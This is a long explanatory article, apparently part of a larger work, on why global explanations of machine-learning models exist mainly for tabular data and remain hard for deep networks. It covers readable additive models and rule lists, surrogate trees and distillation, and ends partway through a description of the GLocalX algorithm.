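# Global Explanation of AI Models: Why It Works Mainly for Relational Data and Remains Hard for Deep Networks

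## What it means to explain a whole model, and what relational data is

A machine-learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. It turns an input, such as a loan application or a photograph, into an output, such as a decision or a label. Many of the most accurate models are opaque, meaning that their developers can look up every number inside them and still not know why an input leads to a particular output. Explainable artificial intelligence is the research field that tries to make such models understandable.

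A local explanation accounts for one particular output, while a global explanation describes how the model behaves over all its inputs. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) requires a global explanation to let a person follow the entire reasoning that leads to every possible outcome. Some faults only show at that scale, and a single decision reveals very little of them. The survey gives the example of a program that St George's Hospital Medical School in London used to screen applicants in the 1970s and 1980s. The program had no field for ethnicity, but surnames and places of birth indirectly indicated it, and women and ethnic minorities had lower chances of an interview.

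Global explanations exist mainly for models that work on tables. They are much rarer for the deep neural networks that process images and language, and researchers disagree about why.

### A loan model in four lines

Suppose a lender's model uses three columns, meaning three named inputs: yearly income, debt and years employed. The model is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in an answer. Each possible ending is a leaf. This tree tests income first, then either debt or years employed, and it has four leaves:

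- Income below $30,000 and debt below $5,000: approve.
- Income below $30,000 and debt of $5,000 or more: refuse.
- Income of $30,000 or more and under two years employed: refuse.
- Income of $30,000 or more and at least two years employed: approve.

Those four lines are a complete global explanation. For an applicant who earns $42,000, owes $9,000 and has been in her job for one year, the local explanation is the third line alone: her income is above the threshold and she has worked for less than two years. This explanation is correct, and she can act on it.

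But her explanation doesn't reveal an oddity in the whole tree. Someone with no debt and one year of employment gets the loan on an income of $29,000 but is refused on $31,000, so a pay rise can make an applicant lose the loan. Noticing this requires comparing the first and third lines, and no applicant receives both.

### Three things called a global explanation

People can read the loan tree directly and work out any of its decisions by hand. The tree is its own description, so the description leaves nothing out. Guidotti and colleagues found that researchers recognise only a few kinds of model as readable in this way: decision trees, rules and linear models. A linear model multiplies each column by a fixed number and adds up the results. A tree with 4,000 leaves is as exact a description as one with four, but it is too large for anyone to keep in mind.

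A surrogate is a simple model trained to copy the outputs of an opaque one. Imagine that the lender really uses a neural network and that the four-line tree is only a copy. The tree then describes the network as far as the two agree, and the usual measure of agreement is fidelity. If *b* is the opaque model, *c* the copy and *D* a set of records, the simplest version is:

fidelity = (number of records *x* in *D* for which *c*(*x*) = *b*(*x*)) ÷ (number of records in *D*)

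Fidelity is calculated like accuracy, but with the opaque model's outputs in place of the true answers. At a fidelity of 96%, the tree's decision differs from the model's for four applications in a hundred, and the tree doesn't show which four. *ReasonX* (2026), a tool that answers questions about a model by reasoning over such a tree, therefore relies on the assumption that the tree's fidelity is high enough.

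A summary gives much less information. The most common kind ranks the columns by influence, which for the loan model might give income first, then years employed, then debt. Nobody could compute a decision from that ranking, because it has no thresholds and leaves out both the fact that debt only counts below $30,000 and the oddity about pay rises. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025), a study of how non-experts read explanations of biased models, makes the similar point that a global explanation may highlight the important columns, while local ones show how individual values shift a prediction.

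Summaries also appear in work on data other than tables, where they are often called "global interpretability". In *PhiNet*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a network that judges whether two recordings come from the same speaker. It compares the recordings one speech sound at a time and combines the similarity scores using learned weights, which are the same for every pair of recordings. The weights therefore rank the sounds by importance, and nasals and vowels rank highly. This ranking is useful for checking the system against what forensic experts listen for, but it does not explain the earlier layers, which turn each sound into the numbers that the system compares. It should therefore count as weaker evidence that someone has explained a model than a four-line tree does.

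### Pixels, neurons and attention

One could in principle treat an image classifier's inputs as columns too, but they would lack the fixed meaning that "debt" has in every row of the lender's table. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values for each pixel, has 150,528 inputs. Pixel 40,112 may be sky in one photograph and part of a beak in the next. Shifting the picture one pixel to the left may change nearly every input, although a person still sees the same bird. A rule such as "if the red value of pixel 40,112 is above 130" could therefore be perfectly faithful to the classifier without helping a reader understand it.

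The classifier is usually a deep neural network, which is built from small calculations called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. A weight therefore sets how strongly one input counts towards one neuron, and training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the examples. The neurons are arranged in layers, each taking the previous layer's results as input, and a network is deep when it has many layers between input and output.

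This arithmetic is all visible, but it is hard to interpret. A layer of 1,000 neurons with 1,000 inputs each already has a million weights, none of which has a name like "years employed".

Current language models are transformers, a type of deep network that splits text into words or parts of words, represents each piece as a list of numbers and revises those lists layer by layer. To revise them, the network uses attention, which computes a score for each pair of pieces. The higher the score, the more information flows from one piece to the other. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "the movie is not that bad", where a high score between "not" and "bad" would let the network treat the two words together. The network computes new scores for each sentence, so although some researchers present them as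 an explanation, they are at best a local one.

### Customers and orders: the two senses of "relational"

In database language a "relation" is simply a table. People who write that global explanation works for relational data often mean no more than that: the data sit in rows and columns. The strict sense is narrower, and covers several tables linked by keys, or an equivalent graph of facts. *Beyond Foreign-Key Connectivity* (2026) illustrates it with a small shop database. Two of its tables, shortened and with invented rows, look like this:

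| customer_id | segment | region |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | private | north |
| C2 | business | south |

| order_id | customer_id | total_amount | status |
|---|---|---|---|
| O1 | C1 | 40 | delivered |
| O2 | C1 | 25 | returned |
| O3 | C2 | 300 | delivered |

The column customer_id appears in both tables and is the key that connects them. It links orders O1 and O2 to the private customer in the north.

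Most models cannot use that link directly. An analyst first flattens the database into one table with a row for each customer, so that C1 becomes "private, north, 2 orders, 65 spent". The row no longer shows that one of the orders was returned. *Relational Deep Learning* (2023) describes this manual joining as the standard practice of its time and proposes instead turning each row into a node in a graph and each key link into an edge. A number of networks now learn from linked tables, but Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026) report in *RelShap* that most machine-learning pipelines still flatten them. Flattening removes the relations in the strict sense before there is a model to explain, so "mainly for relational data" usually means tabular data.

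Relational data differs from ordinary tabular data in more than the number of tables. Akhter, Samad and Ajendla (2026), in *A Fair Benchmarking of Deep Relational Database Learning Models*, point out that ordinary tabular learning treats each row as independent of the others. In a linked database, information about a customer is spread across orders and reviews, most records have a date, and rows depend on each other, as when two customers buy the same product. A method that explains a model of one flat table does not have to account for these links, dates and dependencies.

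Flattening can distort even the explanation of a flat model. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a lender joins a table of applicants with a table of transactions, trains a model on the result and wants to know why a 35-year-old was turned down. Kernel SHAP, a popular method for scoring each column's contribution to one prediction, ranks life_stage as the top reason, with a score of +0.2299. The method replaces some of the applicant's values with other people's, so it tests the model on a 35-year-old whose life stage is "older". That combination is impossible in this data because age determines life stage. When Lee and colleagues allowed only possible combinations, the score of life_stage fell to exactly zero and age ranked first. Their example is local, but averaging such scores into a global ranking could carry over the same error.

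### How strong the pattern is

Guidotti and colleagues sorted 54 methods by what they explain and by the data they accept. A tally of their main table gives these numbers:

| What the method provides | Tables | Images | Text | Any data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation of a whole model | 21 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 22 |
| Explanation of a single outcome | 0 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| A way to inspect a model, such as a plot | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 13 |
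| A model that is readable by design | 9 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 12 |

The top two rows differ sharply. Of the 22 methods for whole models, 19 produce a tree or a set of rules and the other three produce a ranking of columns. Guidotti and colleagues argue that tables are the easiest data format for humans to understand, while images and texts, though easy for the brain, are harder to interpret because they must be turned into lists of numbers before a model can process them.

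However, data type and model type vary together in this tally. Eight of the 22 methods target ordinary neural networks and nine target collections of decision trees, but none was designed for deep networks, while five of the seven single-outcome methods were designed for them. From these numbers alone, we can't tell whether global explanation succeeded because the data were tables or because the models were simpler. The tally also counts published methods but doesn't measure how well they work.

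Three years later, Bodria and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, listed 31 methods for tabular data and marked 18 of them as global or as both global and local. Global methods have since become less rare for images. In the group's later lists, ten of the 36 image methods are global, and all ten use concepts or typical examples rather than pixels. There are still no global methods among the 20 for text.

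Recent papers are mostly consistent with this. *RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Interactive Explainability in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026) describes local and global methods for tabular data as extensively studied and benchmarked. Ma and colleagues, writing about neural networks, call global interpretability "relatively underexplored". However, *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) notes that research used to concentrate on individual predictions and now increasingly aims to explain a model's behaviour across the entire input space.

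The exceptions are instructive because of what they need. Rathore and Tadepalli (2025), in *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence*, describe an image classifier in terms of object parts:

1. For their bird and car datasets, people label parts such as head, wing and beak on 15% of the images in each class, and software transfers the labels to the rest.
2. For each image, a search finds minimal sets of regions that keep at least 90% of the classifier's score while everything else is blurred.
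3. A final step picks a short list of part combinations that covers all the images, for example "head, wing and beak" for a bee-eater.

In effect, this gives the images columns. It requires a layer of human labels, and on a benchmark of 158 categories the transfer got only about 84% of them right. Rathore and Tadepalli also say that the result is not a surrogate, since the same combination may hold for several classes. The combination is enough for the classifier to recognise a bee-eater, but it may not distinguish a bee-eater from other classes.

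Work on language narrows the task instead. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025) extracts global rules from a language model, but only when the model acts as a judge choosing from a fixed set of verdicts. *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026) uses the kind of rule sets long familiar from tabular data, but writes them in ordinary sentences. A reader can check those sentences, but a language model still has to apply them to each document, and the rules don't describe how it does that.

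Even where a global explanation of a vision model exists, it may be too long to use. According to *GLARE* (2026), a faithful one can run to thousands of rules, so it stores them in a database that users query in plain language. Global explanations also exist for models of relational data in the strict sense. For example, *GnnXemplar* (2025) gives one explanation per class for graph neural networks, which update each node of a graph using its neighbours. The pattern of 2018 therefore still holds as a strong tendency, and global explanations are now most clearly lacking for general-purpose language models.

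Researchers have responded to the problem of explaining a whole model in four ways. Some build models that people can read in full, so no separate explanation is needed. Others keep the opaque model and describe its behavior with a simpler model that imitates it. A third group tries to work out what the network's internal parts compute. A fourth group doubts the goal because they think a complete explanation of a large network is either out of reach or unnecessary.

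## The first view: build models that can be read whole

Supporters of the first view would rather avoid opaque models than explain them. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes the best-known case for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She argues that a separate explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that agreed with the model everywhere could replace it.

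Even a copy with very high fidelity can mislead, because it may use different columns to produce the same outputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to the COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a copy could use race to predict the scores even if COMPAS does not use it. A model that people can read directly avoids this problem because it needs no copy to explain it.

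Rudin limits the argument to high-stakes decisions and to finding faults in models. She thinks no single definition of a readable model suits every field. For tables with meaningful columns, she usually prefers models with few terms, since people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. She says such models often predict about as well as opaque ones. Atzmueller, Fürnkranz and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable and interpretable machine learning and data mining*, share her preference for readable models but dispute that claim.

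Tables suit this approach. Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026) point out in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures* that swapping two columns of a table loses no information. Neighbouring columns don't form a shape as neighbouring pixels do, so a model that treats each column separately may lose little.

Rudin accepts that a short list of pixels makes no sense for images. She points instead to networks with a prototype layer, which compare parts of a new photograph with parts of training photographs, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. The network then adds up the weighted similarities to choose a species. People can read this sum, and it actually produces the answer. But the layers that compute how similar two heads are remain an ordinary deep network, so nobody can read the whole model.

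### Adding up a score

An additive model computes a score by adding separate contributions:

score = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

Here β₀ is a constant and xⱼ is the value in column j. Each fⱼ is a curve of any shape that converts this value into points. The last sum covers a few chosen pairs of columns, and readers can view each pair term as a heat map. If the model predicts a price, the score is the predicted price. If it predicts a yes-or-no outcome, the score is the logarithm of the odds, and the probability is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score)).

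Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, built a model of this kind to predict whether a patient with pneumonia will die. Their average patient has a risk of about 10%, which corresponds to a constant of roughly −2.20. The curve for age gives +0.35 at 86, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds about a full point. If every other term happens to be zero, a reader can work out the risk of a feverish 86-year-old by hand:

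| Term | Points |
|---|---|
| Constant | −2.20 |
| Age 86 | +0.35 |
| Temperature 41.6°C | +1.00 |
| All other terms | 0.00 |
| Score | −0.85 |

The probability is 1 ÷ (1 + e^0.85), or about 30%. For a 45-year-old with the same fever, the age curve gives −0.27 instead, so the score is −1.47 and the risk is about 19%. The local explanation is one point from each curve, and the global explanation is the full set of curves and heat maps.

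### How the computer finds the curves

Statisticians have used additive models since the 1980s, usually with smooth curves. The explainable boosting machine, which *InterpretML* (2019) presents as part of a free software package, gets more detailed curves from many tiny decision trees:

1. The algorithm starts from the constant and calculates the residuals, which are the gaps between the true answers and the current predictions.
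2. It trains a small tree to predict the residuals from one column alone. If patients over 80 die more often than the current model predicts, the tree for age gives a positive number above 80.
3. It adds a small fraction of that tree's output to the column's curve, recalculates the residuals and moves to the next column. It then goes round all the columns again, many times.
4. It adds up all the trees for each column, which gives a curve made of steps.
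5. It checks which pairs of columns would best explain the remaining residuals and adds terms for the top few.

Each step is so small that the order of the columns hardly matters. *Analyzing Country-Level Vaccination Rates and Determinants of Practical Capacity* (2025), which applies the method to COVID-19 vaccination, likewise describes fitting each column's tree to the residual left by the previous column. The algorithm can repeat the procedure on random samples of the data and average the results. Caruana and colleagues did this 100 times and used the variation between runs to draw error bars around their curves.

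Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013) introduced the pair terms in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* because earlier studies had found that people could interpret additive models made only of single curves, but that these were much less accurate than models with interactions. The pneumonia model had 1,035 possible pairs, and the procedure kept ten.

### What the sum leaves out

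One can write any function of *p* columns as a constant, plus an effect of each column, plus an effect of each pair, each triple and so on:

f(x) = f₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ) + Σ fⱼₖₗ(xⱼ, xₖ, xₗ) + … + f₁₂…ₚ(x₁, …, xₚ)

When the columns vary independently, only one way of doing this makes every term average zero over each of its own columns. The single-column terms are then called main effects, and the rest are called interactions. An additive model with pairs keeps only the first three groups.

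The four-line loan tree shows what this means. Call income "high" from $30,000 and debt "low" below $5,000, and suppose that all eight combinations of income, debt and years employed are equally common. If approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, the constant is 0.5 and the tree breaks up into four further terms:

| Term | Adds 0.25 for | Subtracts 0.25 for |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | Low debt | High debt |
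| Years employed | Two or more | Under two |
| Income with debt | Low income and low debt, or high income and high debt | The other two combinations |
| Income with years employed | High income and two or more years, or low income and under two | The other two combinations |

The applicant who earns $42,000, owes $9,000 and has worked for one year gets 0.5 − 0.25 − 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, a refusal. The three-way term is zero, so an additive model with pairwise terms can reproduce this tree exactly.

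Income has no main effect here, although the tree tests it first. Someone who looked only at the single curves would conclude that income doesn't matter. Without the pair terms, the model would give an applicant with no debt and one year of employment a score of 0.5 at any income, and it would no longer show the oddity about pay rises. If the lender also started requiring low debt from high earners, the triple term would no longer be zero, so a model limited to single and pair terms could only approximate the decisions. Seet and colleagues see interactions among many columns as the main weakness of additive models, and the number of possible terms rises steeply with the number of columns.

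The additive form makes some exact checks easier. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) studies additive models in which a small neural network computes each curve. People usually read such a curve by plotting sample points, but the plot can miss a dip between two points that is deep enough to reverse a decision. Bassan and colleagues therefore used software that proves how low each curve can go within a given range. They could then find the smallest set of columns whose values guarantee a decision, whatever values the other columns take within that range. Once the software has ranked the columns, the number of checks grows only logarithmically with the number of columns, whereas for ordinary networks it can grow exponentially. The curves of an explainable boosting machine have no such hidden dips, because each one is a finite list of steps.

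### The asthma curve

Supporters of this view often cite the history of the pneumonia model. In the mid-1990s a large US project tested whether machine learning could identify high-risk patients for admission to hospital, so that the others could be treated at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. Another team member's program learned readable rules from the same kind of data, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia.

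In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, published by the American Association for the Advancement of Science, Caruana recalls taking the rule to the project's doctors, who thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model that used this pattern to decide who could stay at home would have endangered asthmatics.

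The networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The team knew several ways to correct it, but could not find out what else the networks had learned. For example, pregnant women might also have looked safe because they got prompt care. The team chose logistic regression, a simpler and less accurate model with one weight per column.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets. It covers 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% died, and has 46 columns from medical histories, examinations, laboratory tests and chest X-rays. They trained an additive model on 9,847 patients and tested it on the other 4,352. The model had 56 terms, and the one for asthma again lowered the predicted risk. They describe repairing this term by setting it to zero or by having experts redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Because every term averages zero over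 the training patients, deleting one leaves their average score unchanged.

Reading the other curves turned up more problems. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed protective, perhaps for the same reason as asthma. The curve for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute, and no patient had a recorded value in that range because someone had entered normal heart rates as zero.

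The readable model still contained the asthma error, but a doctor could see it by reading the model. Correcting it required medical knowledge, because the data included few asthmatics who had gone without intensive treatment. Caruana and colleagues don't report a trial of the repaired model with patients. Their second model, which predicts readmission to hospital, has over 4,000 terms. They don't show the whole model, only the six terms that contributed most to the prediction for each of three patients.

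### Short trees and rule lists

Decision trees and rule lists are the other main family of readable models for tables. A rule list is a chain of if-then rules in which the first match decides. Rudin gives one that predicts whether a person in Broward County, Florida, will be arrested within two years:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
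- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

She reports that this list is about as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. Longer forms are also more likely to contain errors. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of all COMPAS forms will have at least one.

Older algorithms build trees and lists greedily: they add whichever condition helps most at the moment and later prune the ones that turned out to be useless. According to Rudin, they may end up with 200 conditions where five would do. The algorithm behind the Broward County list, called CORELS, instead looks for the list with the smallest value of

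share of training cases that the list gets wrong + λ × number of rules

The number λ is the penalty for each rule. At λ = 0.01, an extra rule must reduce the error by at least one percentage point to justify including it. Suppose a list with three rules gets 34% of cases wrong and one with twelve rules gets 30% wrong. With the penalty added, their totals are 0.37 and 0.42, so the shorter list scores better.

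"Optimal" means the algorithm has proved that no other list in the family it searches has a lower total on the training data. It doesn't mean that the list will be the best on new people or that its conditions cause arrests, and a person still has to choose λ. Checking every possible list would take far too long even for a fairly small dataset, so CORELS uses theorems to rule out large groups of lists at once. It solved the Broward County problem in under a minute.

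Researchers have applied the same idea to points systems like those doctors use. The RiskSLIM algorithm looks for whole-number points between −10 and 10 and penalises each column it uses. One of its models for predicting arrest within three years is an additive model with five terms that someone can work out on paper. A total of 0 points means a risk of 26.9%, and 2 points means 73.1%.

Atzmueller and colleagues note that people may not understand even a very concise model if its column names mean nothing to them.

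### Rules that follow the links between tables

All these models need their data in a single table. Inductive logic programming handles relational data in the strict sense, learning rules with variables from facts in several tables. Atzmueller and colleagues count it among the methods whose results are readable by design.

Take the shop database again and suppose that the owner wants to know who will stop buying. Private customer C1 has left, while business customer C2 has stayed. Add two more customers who stayed: C3, a private customer with one delivered order, and C4, a business customer with one returned order. A learner could proceed like this:

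1. It starts with the rule "every customer leaves", which is right about C1 and wrong about the other three.
2. It adds the condition that the customer is private. The rule now covers C1 and C3.
3. It follows the key customer_id into the orders table and adds the condition that the customer has a returned order. Only C1 is left, so the rule makes no more mistakes.

In logical notation, the result is:

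leaves(C) ← customer(C, private, R), order(O, C, A, returned)

The capital letters are variables, where C stands for any customer, R for a region, O for an order and A for its amount. The comma between the two conditions means "and". The rule means that a customer leaves if they are private and at least one of their orders was returned. In a larger database, the learner would set aside the customers this rule explains and look for more rules to cover the rest.

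A learner given a flattened table could have found this rule only if an analyst had added a column for returned orders. The rule also works unchanged for a customer with one order or a thousand, and a longer rule could link two customers through a product that both bought. So people can read a model of strictly relational data too, as long as it has few rules. Finding those rules is hard because every additional table and variable gives the learner many more candidates to try.

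### Same predictions, different stories

The curves of an additive model are ambiguous if two columns contain the same information. For example, if the lender's table lists both yearly and monthly income, one model might give high earners 0.4 points for yearly income and none for monthly income. Another might give 0.2 points for each, and a third +1.0 for yearly and −0.6 for monthly. All three give every real applicant the same score, but the third seems to penalise people for a high monthly income.

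The explainable boosting machine tends towards the even split because it fits the columns in turn, in small steps. *InterpretML* presents this as a way to reduce the effects of correlated columns. The even split avoids the strangest curves, but it makes each of the two columns look half as important as income really is. *Cross Feature Selection to Eliminate Spurious Interactions and Single Feature Dominance* (Charran, 2023) adds that redundant columns can produce pair terms that reflect no real interaction. It selects columns in a different way and reports better results on three datasets.

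Caruana and colleagues accept the general point and warn that adding or removing a column and retraining would change other curves, so readers should not treat the curves as causal effects. Deleting the asthma term may also fail to remove its whole effect from the model, because columns such as chronic lung disease may carry part of it.

Rudin argues that accurate, readable models should often exist. Because data are finite, many different models may fit a dataset almost equally well. She calls the set of all models that come close to the best accuracy the Rashomon set. If that set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model. She offers this as a theory and supports it with the observation that very different algorithms often perform about equally well on the same dataset.

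The same observation is a reason not to read too much into any one of these models. If a hundred rule lists predict arrest equally well, the one that uses age and prior offences is only one possible explanation of who gets arrested, and a small change in the data could produce another. Rudin responds that the variety is useful because experts can choose the model that makes most sense to them. This works for explaining the model, since the court will use whichever list it adopts to make decisions. It doesn't help someone who wants to learn about the world from the list, and an expert who picks the most plausible model may only confirm what they already believed.

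### What people do with a readable model

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested readable models on people in four experiments with 3,800 participants. The participants estimated prices of New York apartments with the help of a model that used either two columns or eight. Some saw its arithmetic and others saw only its predictions, which were the same for everyone. The two-column version is about as readable as a model can be:

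price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

People who saw this formula were clearly better at guessing what the model would predict. But they were no more likely to follow its predictions on ordinary apartments, even though doing so would have made their own estimates more accurate on average. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight columns made the largest errors, both in guessing the model's predictions and in estimating the prices.

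For an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, the formula gives $1,516,000, which is far too much because the formula adds value for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. More surprisingly, people in the first two experiments who could see the arithmetic corrected this price less than people who couldn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted them from the odd layout. The other two experiments fit that idea, because the difference disappeared when participants made their own estimates before seeing the model, and again when a message pointed out the unusual combination of rooms.

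This bears directly on Rudin's argument about COMPAS, which ignores how serious the current crime is. She expects that a judge who could see this omission would adjust for it. Participants who could see that the two-column formula ignored bedrooms adjusted for it less than the other participants did. But they were members of the public paid a couple of dollars, and judges may take more care.

Data scientists had trouble too. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020), eleven of them examined a model that predicts income from US census data, in which the researchers had planted common faults. Six used an additive model from the InterpretML package, and five used an opaque collection of trees with explanations from SHAP, the family of column-scoring methods that includes Kernel SHAP. On average, the participants noticed 2.5 of the six faults. In one, the researchers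 had replaced the age of a tenth of the high earners with 38, which produced a spike at that age. Only four people questioned the spike, and one who had the additive model decided that it made sense.

A survey of 197 data scientists then compared the two tools on a larger scale. Those who used the additive model answered questions about the plots more accurately, were more confident that they understood them and found the task less demanding. But only 1.9% of all respondents could accurately say what the score on the single-column plots measured, though about two thirds considered the models ready for use. Some respondents saw plots with the column names shuffled so that the least important column appeared at the top. They found the models less reasonable but were no less willing to deploy them. The additive model's advantage supports the first view, but part of it may come from the design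 of the software, because the two groups also saw different styles of plot.

Supporters of readable models can reply that these experiments test the presentation and the readers more than the models. In the apartment study, a warning message removed the harm, and in the survey, people with more experience of machine learning read the plots better and were less willing to deploy the model. Readability may also matter most to the people who check a model before anyone uses it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues came up with the three-bathroom apartment by noticing in the formula how much a bathroom adds to the predicted price, and they say such a case would have been harder to find with an opaque model.

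## The second view: explain a trained model from outside with a simpler copy

Rudin's advice to build a readable model only helps people who get to choose the model, and auditors usually don't. A regulator examining a lender's software can often do little more than submit records and look at the outputs. Supporters of the second view think this can be enough to explain the model. They keep the opaque model, query it as often as they like and use its outputs to train a simpler model, called a surrogate.

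Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, made an early case for explaining a trained network with a simpler copy in the mid-1990s. Neural networks often predicted better than decision trees, and they wanted to keep that accuracy while giving people a model they could read. They noticed that a trained network can supply unlimited labeled examples. A hospital has records of a limited number of heart patients, but a network trained on those records will classify any patient a researcher invents.

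Pedreschi, Giannotti and colleagues (2019), several of whom also worked on the survey of 54 methods, later argued for the same strategy in *Meaningful Explanations of Black Box AI Decision Systems*. They have two users in mind, a developer who wants to be free to use any kind of model and an auditor who can only query somebody else's. Neither needs a copy that is right everywhere, so Rudin's objection that every copy must be wrong somewhere doesn't settle whether a copy is useful to them, which depends on how often it is wrong and on which cases.

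### Growing a tree from a network's answers

Craven and Shavlik's algorithm, TREPAN, builds a decision tree as follows:

1. The network labels every training record. The tree learns from these labels and never sees the true answers.
2. TREPAN picks the leaf where a further test could improve fidelity most. It scores each leaf as the share of records that reach it × (1 − fidelity at that leaf). A leaf that receives 40% of the records and has a fidelity of 90% scores 0.04, so it comes before one that receives 5% and has a fidelity of 50%, which scores 0.025.
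3. It gathers at least 1,000 records for that leaf. If too few training records reach it, TREPAN invents more that pass all the tests above the leaf, and the network labels them.
4. It finds the best test on a single column and tries to extend it to a test such as "at least two of these three conditions hold".
5. It stops splitting a leaf once it is 95% confident that the network gives at least 95% of the records there the same answer. The whole tree may have at most 15 tests.

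The third step is the main advance over ordinary tree learning, which runs short of data as the tree gets deeper. The heart disease dataset has only 303 patients, so TREPAN had to generate most of the records it used there.

| Dataset | Network's accuracy | Accuracy of an ordinary tree | Accuracy of TREPAN's tree | Fidelity of TREPAN's tree | Tests in TREPAN's tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 11.8 |
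| Promoters (a type of DNA sequence) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 10.0 |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 11.2 |

On all four datasets, the tree that copied the network was more accurate than the tree that learned from the data directly. For protein-coding DNA it was also far smaller, with 10 tests instead of 155. But on the promoter data, the copy disagreed with the network on about one case in seven. The networks were tiny by today's standards, with a single hidden layer of at most 40 neurons. No dataset had more than 64 columns.

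TREPAN's invented records can also be impossible, because it draws each column's value separately, according to how common that value is in the training data. It can invent a 22-year-old who has worked for 33 years. Some of the tree's few tests may then describe how the network treats people who cannot exist.

### Copying a network into curves

A copy doesn't have to be a tree. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, copied neural networks into additive models. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. If F(xₜ) is the network's score for record t, the student is the set of curves hⱼ that minimises

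(1/T) × Σₜ [F(xₜ) − h₀ − Σⱼ hⱼ(xₜⱼ)]²

where T is the number of records and xₜⱼ is the value of column j in record t. The student learns from scores rather than yes-or-no decisions, which gives it more information, since a narrow approval and a confident one now look different.

Fidelity here is the typical gap between the two models' scores in log-odds (the square root of the average squared gap), so lower is better. For networks with two hidden layers of 512 neurons, the gap was 0.35 on the pneumonia data and 0.15 on credit data from the company FICO. If the network gives a patient a 10% risk of dying, a gap of 0.35 means the copy gives about 7% or 14%.

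The curves did much worse on a dataset of bicycle rentals. The network's error against the true numbers was 0.38, and the copy's was 0.98. Rentals peak from 7 to 9 in the morning and from 5 to 7 in the evening on working days, but in the middle of the day at weekends. A single curve for the hour has to average the two patterns. Adding pair terms reduced the copy's error to 0.60, and Tan and colleagues also found a three-way interaction with temperature. A faithful copy of this network therefore needs interaction terms, which make it harder to read.

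A copy might describe the data rather than the network. To check this, Tan and colleagues added 1 to the rental figures whenever humidity was between 55 and 65, retrained the network and copied it again. The new copy's humidity curve had a bump of the right height in the right place. In another test, they trained a network on medical values that experts had grouped into ranges, and trained its copy on the ungrouped values. The copy's curves still showed the steps between the ranges, which it could only have learned from the network.

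The FICO example is probably the best argument for copying. For 16 columns, the company had encouraged modellers to make the score move in one direction only. The copy's curves moved the right way for 15 of them, but the curve for months since the most recent credit account rose where it should have fallen. Tan and colleagues then tested the original network by setting that column to a range of values for every record, and found that the score rose for 70% of the records. Because they confirmed the suspected fault in the network, the finding doesn't depend on the copy being exact.

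### Merging thousands of local rules

Pedreschi and colleagues admit that global rule sets trained on an opaque model's decisions are often either too crude to be accurate or too complex to read. Their remedy is to explain single decisions first and then merge the explanations. This relies on three assumptions:

- Explanations should take the form of logic, such as if-then rules.
- However complicated the model is overall, the boundary between its decisions is probably simple near any one record.
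- Similar records have similar explanations, which can be combined into slightly more general ones.

They defend the second and third by arguing that a model with a complicated boundary around every record has probably memorised its training data and will fail on new cases. That is plausible for tables but harder to defend for image classifiers, because tiny pixel changes can flip the decision of a network that does well on new photographs.

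Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues (2021), in *GLocalX*, turned the plan into an algorithm:

1. For each record, an earlier method called LORE invents similar records, has the model label them, fits a small decision tree and reads off the rule that applies to the original record.
2. GLocalX looks for the two most similar sets of rules. Similarity is the number of records that both sets cover, divided by the number that at least one covers.
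3. It merges the two sets, widening rules that agree and narrowing rules that conflict.
4. It keeps the merged set only if a score that rewards fidelity and penalises long rules gets no worse. Then it looks for the next pair.
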